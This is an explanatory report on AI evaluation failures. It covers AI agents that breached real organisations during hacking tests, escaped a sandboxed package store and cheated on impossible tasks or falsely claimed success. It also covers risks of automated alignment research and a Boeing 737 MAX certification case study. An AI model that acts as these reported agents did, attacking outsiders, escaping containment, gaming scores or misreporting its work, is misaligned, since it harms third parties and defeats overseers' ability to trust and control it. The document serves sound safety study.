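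An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. In each one, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computers and was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

In these evaluations, models attacked real organisations partly because they had been told, wrongly, that everything they could reach was part of a test. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better because it recognises a test, but bad behaviour in a test can be as hard to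 interpret as good behaviour.

A mistaken belief does not fully explain the models' behaviour, because Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and continued anyway. In two of those runs, it continued after deciding that the real company must be part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic hopes that this reflects progress, since the research model was the newest of the three models, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish it.

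### Three months before Australia heard

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also searched its older records and found that on 18 June an agent had obtained non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of this in August and that, according to the company, the agent accessed no personal health records.

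According to documents released by the Australian government and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, so OpenAI's records contained a sign of trouble before the break-in. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. It did not tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for security tips. Staff saw the email the next day and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

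Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to learn more of the facts before telling those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When it became public | How the developer discovered it |
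|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | While gathering transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Own search, after OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Late September | Own search, after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Security alert, then a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face |

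OpenAI took about a week to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack, and by then the victim had already noticed the attack. Neither Services Australia nor the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its first three incidents had noticed anything. Those incidents went undiscovered for between eight weeks and about three months, until the developers looked for them.

### Searching for incidents that nobody noticed

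Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and that the agents missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed this set in August while preparing material for METR. It contained the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to another organisation's systems in January.

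Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the search, because they serve the same purpose as planted faults. But a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests that Irregular had built and involved a model wrongly told that it had no internet access, so the search might be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

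In August, METR (2026) wrote that after an initial scan it had no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its evaluations, and promised a fuller update. In October, OpenAI was still reviewing its records with AI models, spending over $500,000 a day, and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

### Which assumptions a check could have tested

Anthropic could have discovered its mistake before the first test by trying to open an outside website from each test machine. Reading transcripts at random would have been a much worse way to find the break-ins, because only six of the 141,006 runs involved one, and a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic concludes that careful checks of internet access before testing and live monitoring during the tests would have helped expose the problem sooner.

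OpenAI could have learnt almost as easily that its agents could contact one another. They could leave messages in the package store using the access OpenAI had given them, so a tester with the same access could have left a note from one agent's environment and looked for it from another's. The routes to the internet were harder to foresee. Some depended on weaknesses in the store's software that even its maker did not know about, so OpenAI could not have checked for each one in advance. But once agents had reached the internet in May, OpenAI had good reason to stop assuming that the store would contain them. In July it blocked the routes it knew of and resumed testing, and agents found another within two days. OpenAI now plans to run regular automated attacks on its own environment and to use several independent barriers, so that one unknown weakness is not enough to let agents out.

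Checking the tasks might also have helped. Wijk and colleagues report that an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be hacked in the way the test requires. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, and OpenAI lists these tasks among the causes of the incident. The agent that first tried to get around the restrictions in May also had an impossible task, though OpenAI had not intended this. The task required files from the internet.

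Designers can look for impossible tasks by having someone attempt each one with only the information and tools that the model will have. For SWE-bench Verified, engineers could have written repairs from the descriptions without seeing the original repair. If the tests rejected a repair that other engineers judged correct, the designers would have known to examine the tests. Three reviewers read each problem but evidently missed faulty tests, perhaps because a test that expects a particular function name looks reasonable to someone who has already seen that name in the solution.

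## Safety assessments built from AI-generated research

Epoch AI could correct its maths problems because each has a right answer that a mathematician can work out. A developer deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release has no such answer to check against and must judge from indirect evidence, most of which AI systems may soon produce.

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some alignment researchers have proposed handing much of this work to AI agents. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine how this could go wrong.

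In the plan, people first build an agent that can run experiments and confirm that it is not scheming, that is, strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agent then helps produce evidence about a slightly more capable successor. If the evidence is good enough, the successor joins the research on the next system, and people hand over more of the work each time. At every step, the developer needs an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into a single estimate of how likely the next system is to be safe.

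### Failing without knowing it

Bowkis and colleagues describe three ways the plan could fail. The first agent could be scheming and sabotage the research. People and agents could fail to find a way to make the next system safe, in which case the developer would know and could hold it back. Or the research could contain serious errors that nobody noticed, and the developer would release an unsafe system while confident that it was safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the third failure could happen even if no agent sabotaged the research.

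Some research tasks have clear criteria, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. Others do not, though people may still judge them well. Few people could define what makes a photograph a picture of a bus, for example, but almost anyone can recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the problem lies with tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. As an example of flawed judgement, they cite the widespread belief among 19th-century physicists that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

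Two such tasks matter most for a safety assessment. The first is judging how much indirect results reveal about the system itself. A developer cannot put a possibly dangerous system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers study something related, such as the system's answers in an honesty test or the behaviour of a weaker model. The second task is combining many such results into one estimate, allowing for the ways they could all be wrong together.

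Agents will probably take over more of these judgements. At first, people would choose the goals and write the assessments, but an agent searching for bad behaviour would already decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript. Later, agents would propose their own measures of safety and draft the assessments, while people reviewed the work much as a funding body reviews the research it pays for. A flaw in one of those measures would then affect all the research that relied on it.

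### Why reviewers could miss more errors

People make errors of judgement in research too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's errors could be harder to find.

Training an AI on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers do not notice. How strongly ordinary training has this effect is uncertain, because Wen and colleagues' experiment is disputed.

Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the file's purpose to the model under test. This is easy to correct once somebody notices it. Strange mistakes can be conspicuous, so this concern applies mainly to those in places that reviewers do not check.

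Agents with the same training are likely to share mistakes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of language models. Of the methods they proposed against sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents had read the same survey of earlier research and could see one another's results, so shared training may not be the main cause of this similarity. But Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating, so all three could have had the same blind spots.

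The volume of research also leaves reviewers less time for each result and makes it harder to see which results depend on the same assumption. The agents in this experiment produced 1,601 methods, more than people could have checked by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues had the agents describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results, and another AI monitor rejected papers that did not match the code.

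The safety case for an AI system far more capable than today's may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. This is speculative, since no such system exists. An argument that only seemed to make sense would be more dangerous than one people knew they could not follow.

Current models' errors are often easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. The testers could recognise the false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible. They would have no such advantage when reviewing work on an open research question.

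The last premise is that nothing safely exposes the errors before release. Physicists recovered from their mistake about the aether because experiments contradicted them. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the first clear evidence against it may be the harm it was meant to prevent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasts this with making AI more capable, where developers have objective measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure.

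This premise is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm the first time they fail. OpenAI and Anthropic learned from the break-ins of 2026 because the damage was small enough to recover from. But those lessons may not carry over to more capable systems, which might hide their misbehaviour better.

### Five tests with one blind spot

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every piece of evidence in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that a new system is not scheming. If all ten assume the same false theory of how AI systems behave, they may all fail together.

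In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe and runs five tests on it. Safe models always pass, but each test misses an unsafe model 20% of the time. The new model passes all five.

If the tests fail independently, an unsafe model passes all of them with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this model is unsafe is

0.1 × 0.00032 / (0.1 × 0.00032 + 0.9),

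or about 0.004%.

Now suppose that half of each test's misses come from one shared blind spot. All five tests might work only if a model cannot tell that it is being tested, but one unsafe model in ten can tell and behaves well until the test is over. Each test also independently misses a ninth of the other unsafe models, so its overall miss rate is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9, or 20%. But an unsafe model now passes all five tests about 10% of the time. The chance that a model passing all five is unsafe is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9), or about 1.1%, roughly 300 times higher than if all misses were independent.

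| Tests passed | Risk if tests fail independently | Risk with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.000001% | 1.1% |

With the blind spot, further tests of the same kind add almost nothing after the second. A developer willing to accept a risk of one in a thousand should release the model if the tests are independent but not if they share the blind spot, and the test results look the same in both cases. The difference in risk also grows as the developer repeats the plan. Over ten systems, each with the same risk, the chance of releasing at least one unsafe system would be about 0.04% with independent tests and over 10% with the blind spot.

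The developer could look for the blind spot by running all five tests on models it had deliberately made unsafe. Checking the tests one at a time would not reveal it, because each test misses 20% of unsafe models whether or not the blind spot exists. With 30 deliberately unsafe models, there would be a 96% chance that at least one passed every test if the blind spot existed, and a 1% chance if the tests were independent. As with other planted faults, this works only if some of the 30 have the ability that creates the blind spot.

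Comparing the tests in pairs may not be enough either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that pieces of evidence can be uncorrelated in pairs and still depend on one another as a group. For example, three tests could each miss half of all unsafe models, and any two of them could both miss the same quarter, as independent tests would. All three could still miss that same quarter, whereas independent tests would all miss only an eighth. The correlations can also change suddenly if a new model gains an ability that several earlier studies had assumed it lacked.

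The developer could avoid some of this difficulty by asking an agent to select a few key papers for the assessment, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's selection.

### The case for automating the research

In 2022, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI system just good enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith defends a version that would do this research at least as well as the best human experts. His main reason is that if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while alignment research still depends on a small number of people, those people will probably not finish soon enough. Automated research could then be worth having even if it contained more hidden errors than human research, because there would otherwise be too little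 research.

Carlsmith expects AI-generated research to be much easier to evaluate when it aims to improve a score or resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Much alignment research consists of experiments, so he would automate experimental work first and use the agents to find better ways of judging conceptual work. The agents could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help lets people find mistakes they had missed. Or they could withhold recent string theory results from an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce those results with the AI's help.

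He also thinks people can judge an AI partly by how it works and how it has behaved elsewhere. If an AI trained on easy physics problems also solves harder ones that people can mark, that is some evidence that it can solve problems too hard for them to mark. Bowkis and colleagues reply that such evidence is only as good as the measurements behind it. If honesty tests did not measure honesty well, an agent could learn to predict their results perfectly and still be unable to recognise dishonesty.

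Carlsmith accepts part of their argument. He says that a safety case for the first automated researchers would be partly conceptual, because somebody would have to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He also concedes that developers might not get a second chance after a mistake in it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people could make this first assessment without major conceptual advances. They disagree largely about whether success on work that people can check is good evidence of success on work that they can't.

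In the discussion below his post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Clymer (2025) says he would trust an AI on questions that people cannot judge if it appeared competent and safe, was not faking its good behaviour, and seemed likely to stay that way. A key test would be whether it revised its views in response to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, objected that an AI trained on people's judgments learns to exploit the flaws in those judgments. He imagined a foundation that holds an essay contest to find its own mistakes about AI, but whose judges always give the prize to an essay arguing that the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on these decisions would learn to reassure the foundation, and the foundation would think it had sought out criticism.

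Clymer agreed that training an AI to say what people want to hear would not work. He suggested moving in small steps, in which an AI that imitates three months of a researcher's work builds one that imitates six months, and so on. He thought the main danger would then be an AI that only pretended to be a faithful imitation, and that developers could learn to detect this through experiments. Another commenter replied that when signs of deception disappear after training, developers mostly cannot tell whether they have removed the deception or only the signs. Clymer conceded this would take careful thought and paranoia. He also said the imitation scheme was only an illustration and probably far from the best approach.

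### Research with and without a score

Two experiments from 2026 tested agents on opposite kinds of work. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at or with Anthropic, gave their agents problems whose solutions could be scored. Five agents worked on each of ten kinds of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. After each attempt, a separate program tested the newly trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the results to decide what to try next.

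The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods also beat the best human ones on the seven problems for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas. But the agents could learn from every score, while the 28 researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' best result was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, which would make it look better than it was.

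People chose the measures before the agents began. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. A developer who used only that benchmark would have seen the score rise and could have thought the problem was solved.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, but some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. The true number could be higher, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents that try harder for a high score might tamper with the scoring.

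In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, close to the released model's 72%. This resembles the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, in which one system helps to align its successor. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that same audit score, and neither percentage is an estimate of how likely the model is to be safe. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to research that is hard for people to supervise.

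Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied research tasks that come without a score. They took research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then rated the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

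The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The agents' judgement was much worse. One agent had to find a way to detect when data no longer resembles what a model was built for. Six approaches failed in the first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, the agent wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. The reviewer called that argument "a huge leap".

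The agent treated a weak search that found nothing as strong evidence that there was nothing to find, much as people did when they researched GPT-4's answers. An agent that reasoned this way when checking a new model for hidden faults could declare the model safe after a few poor tests.

| Task | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour | Benchmarks chosen in advance, including a hidden one | Improvement on all ten |
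| Improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Score on an automated audit | 65%, against 72% for the released model |
| Do the engineering for two research projects | Whether the code and experiments ran | Success with little human help |
| Answer two open research questions | Judgement of experts on those questions | Both papers rejected |
| Decide whether a new system is safe to release | No direct measure before release | Neither experiment tried this |

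The rejected papers are evidence that agents cannot yet do this work, but the reviewers, who had spent months on the same questions, saw what was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that convinces such reviewers and is still mistaken. Better agents could make this more likely if the persuasiveness of their papers improves faster than their judgement.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the experts but were more lenient. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft and usually returned a "weak reject". The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewer may reject every paper regardless of quality. To find out, they would have needed to show it good papers too.

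The study covered only two papers, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers also openly doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failings, although that agent used up its whole budget in about two days.

### Testing the judgement behind an assessment

Bowkis and colleagues want developers to train agents that are reliable at hard-to-supervise tasks, rather than leave all the research to people. The two routes they consider most promising are scalable oversight and training agents on easier tasks while predicting how far the skill carries over. But debate and similar oversight methods break a question into parts whose answers combine simply, while the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities whose errors may be correlated. A judge would also have to decide questions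 on which experts may disagree, such as how much can be learned about a real model from an experiment on a deliberately unsafe one.

One proposal is to practise on research whose outcome is already known. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tried to find them. Researchers could also test how well agents predict events that tend to happen together. Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then score these by how well a different agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to check and fewer correlations to estimate, but a mistake shared by the original papers could survive in the shorter version.

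A developer could also list the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and recalculate the risk with each assumption removed. In the invented example, the assumption that models cannot recognise a test would appear beside all five results, and the developer would see that five passes were little stronger evidence than two. The list would still omit any assumption that nobody had noticed.

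## What the regulator did not know when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also rely on safety assessments that others have written. In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that the FAA had approved without fully understanding it.

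After the second crash, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. This group, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated separately and produced *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

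### A small system that grew

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, so it could not detect when that sensor was wrong.

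Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed when close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and it extended MCAS to cover this. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which included only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified Revision E. Boeing did not update the assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case.

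Boeing also concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that pilots would fully correct the stabiliser each time. If each activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and pilots reversed only 1.5, four activations would leave it four degrees out of position. MCAS activated four times on the Ethiopian flight and more than 20 times on the Indonesian one.

The FAA's rules for updated aircraft made the sensor easy to overlook. They require a manufacturer to examine whatever it has changed and whatever the change affects. The sensor was the same as on earlier 737s and MCAS did not affect it, but MCAS relied on its readings, so a sensor fault now had a new consequence. Boeing had analysed only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS,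 so Boeing did not repeat the analysis after adding MCAS and missed the danger of a single false reading.

### What each group knew

| Group | What it knew | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| FAA flight-test staff | Boeing had changed MCAS | A safety assessment that covered the change |
| FAA certification engineers | An earlier description of MCAS | News of the change |
| FAA board that assessed pilot training | Boeing's list of differences from the previous 737 | A full account of MCAS |
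| Airline pilots | A procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself | The fact that MCAS existed |

The contrast between the FAA's flight testers and its engineers comes from a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which Courthouse News reported. In the same timeline, the inspector general faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents about the changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

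The information the FAA did receive was hard to piece together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found descriptions of MCAS scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers about the previous 737. Boeing submitted its summary of the hazards too late for the FAA to influence the design, and the assumptions behind it stayed in Boeing's internal files.

In early 2016, around the time of Revision D, Boeing removed MCAS from the draft manual for pilots. The review concluded that the training board probably did not know the full effect of the new design, and so would not have known that it lacked information. Someone who knew about the change could have revealed the gap by reading the board's list of differences.

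The FAA did raise one useful concern, that many small differences between the old and new 737s might together call for more pilot training. Boeing answered that there was no precedent for considering cumulative effects and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

Pilots also did not pass on everything they learned. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes how MCAS activated wrongly on the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, which saved the flight. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not the stabiliser's movement or the remedy, so the next crew had to diagnose the problem and find the remedy themselves.

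### Boeing employees who checked for the FAA

Like most aviation authorities, the FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check the manufacturer's aircraft on the regulator's behalf. It initially delegated approval of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and later delegated more, including safety documents about MCAS that it had first kept for itself. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers.

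The Joint Authorities Technical Review considers that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays involved. But delegating the MCAS documents removed one of the FAA's best chances to discover what it had missed. The reviewers believe that FAA specialists who knew the details would have asked for further analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way. They also think the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been directly involved, though they made that judgment in hindsight, after two crashes.

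Boeing's procedures discouraged the employees acting for the FAA from contacting the agency. They had to try to settle questions inside Boeing first and submit a summary of any conversation with FAA engineers. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on these employees. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one of them raised concerns in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

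The committee also describes intense pressure to keep the MAX on schedule, because Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo. Such pressure makes people reluctant to reopen finished work, but there is less evidence that it explains the outdated safety assessment. Boeing's recorded reason for not updating the assessment was that it judged high speed to be the critical case.

### Four seconds

Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS if it activated wrongly. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they respond to a deliberate fault, often allowing one second to notice it and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat this delay as a prediction of airline pilots' response time. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees, a change Boeing thought pilots could overcome.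 In ten seconds, it would move the full 2.5 degrees.

The reviewers found no studies to support the four-second response time that the guidance assumed. In FAA experiments, private pilots had taken many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to faults. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took much longer than four seconds, even when they expected the event. On the MAX, a faulty sensor could also set off other alarms, and Boeing's analysis did not adequately allow for the distraction. Nobody designed a test of how pilots would cope with MCAS because it had not been flagged as needing one.

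At least one test result contradicted the assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing could have followed up by testing ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a false sensor reading and all the alarms it would trigger, without telling them what would fail.

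### Ignorance and concealment

Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test pilot's result. It was not required to, although the committee calls its silence inexcusable. Boeing more clearly concealed a fault in an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It knew that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but kept delivering the planes without telling the FAA or pilots.

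The committee also cites a 2013 internal email about a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older function, which would avoid extra certification work and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA agreed with the plan. If Boeing carried it out for that reason, some of the confusion in the documents was deliberate.

In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. That November, he discovered in a simulator that MCAS also operated at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. The chief technical pilot's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

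The investigators disagree about how much blame the FAA deserves. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accuses it of "grossly insufficient oversight". In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, two senior Republicans on the committee stress that the FAA followed its process, but accept that it must re-evaluate the assumptions behind its decisions. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG, 2021) also concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process, but found a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It reported that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

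The committee wants to require manufacturers to disclose results like the test pilot's. This would help against concealment, but engineers cannot disclose dangers they have not recognised. To find those dangers, the FAA would need to do more of its own analysis.

### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar failure in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing seven astronauts, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Vaughan rejected the common explanation that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules. She used the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's division of labour, hierarchy and paperwork can keep people from understanding what others know, even if nobody is hiding anything.

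The FAA's flight testers and certification engineers each had specialist work to do, and the news that MCAS had changed did not reach everyone who needed it. Longer documents might have made this worse, because the certification had already produced so many.

Vaughan's other well-known concept, the normalisation of deviance, describes how people come to accept a warning sign because earlier ones did no harm. Hot gas had damaged the shuttle's seals on previous flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The concept comes closer to describing the months between the two MAX crashes than the certification itself, when there was no series of similar near-misses to explain away. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and again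 relied on pilots to handle a failure.

Beliefs about risk can also differ sharply within one organisation. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two in 135 flights. If every flight carried the same risk, the chance of losing at least two was about 39% on the engineers' estimate and about one in a million on the managers'.

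Very small probability estimates often depend on an untested assumption. Boeing had to show that one type of MCAS failure had a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing multiplied the chance of the system failing by 1 in 1,000, because the aircraft would rarely be in certain flight conditions. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would therefore have met the requirement. The Review said this was not a standard approach. The approach also offered no protection against a false sensor reading during an ordinary climb.

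### Whether the reforms worked

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gives the FAA more say over which of their employees act on its behalf, and orders a review of assumptions about pilots' reactions. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to activate only once for each high-nose event. A board of independent experts evaluated the new design, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

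The redesign removed the fault behind the crashes, but this does not show that the FAA would find a different fault. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit, yet DOT OIG said it was "not clear" that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk concerns at Boeing. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, describes a later audit that found weaknesses in how the FAA oversees the production of 737s and 787s. That audit covers manufacturing, so it does not show whether the certification of new designs has improved.

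Even the new tests of pilots' reactions are in doubt. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. If a manufacturer influences how quickly pilots respond in a test, the result does not show how quickly they would respond without that influence.

A better measure might be whether FAA staff feel able to raise problems. In a 2020 draft survey cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 49% of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason that staff did not report them. Repeating the survey would show whether this has changed much sooner than crash statistics would. Airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, so it would take about nine million flights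 without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that a new model's fatal crash rate was no worse than 1 in 3 million.

### From airliners to AI models

An outside evaluator of an AI model is in a position like the FAA's, because the developer knows more about the model and can change it after the evaluation. The evaluator could ask which version of the model each piece of evidence describes, and repeat the important tests if the developer has since trained the model further or given it new tools. It could also ask for access to the developer's engineers that doesn't depend on their managers' permission.

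Unchanged parts also need to be reviewed when the system around them changes. A failure of the MAX's sensor became more dangerous when Boeing connected the sensor to MCAS. Similarly, a software store that safely contained one AI model may not contain a more capable one.

Aviation regulators also have the advantage of a settled standard of airworthiness, which sorts failures by severity and sets a maximum probability for the serious ones. AI developers and evaluators have no comparable agreement on what counts as safe enough. The MAX's certification shows that an aircraft can satisfy such rules and still be unsafe, but investigators could at least identify which assumptions had failed.

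Accident investigators also had flight recorders, and nobody could overlook the crashes. AI developers discovered some break-ins by their models only months later, when they searched their own records. The FAA could ground the MAX, but an outside AI evaluator often needs the developer's permission even to run tests.

The most important difference between the 737 MAX and AI may be how much the developer knows. Boeing's engineers could write down exactly when MCAS would activate and how far it would move the stabiliser, so fuller disclosure would have given the FAA much of what it lacked. Nobody can write a similar description of everything a large AI model will do. An evaluator could read all of a developer's files and still miss a dangerous behaviour that the developer has not discovered.

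## Legal duties to understand an AI system's limits

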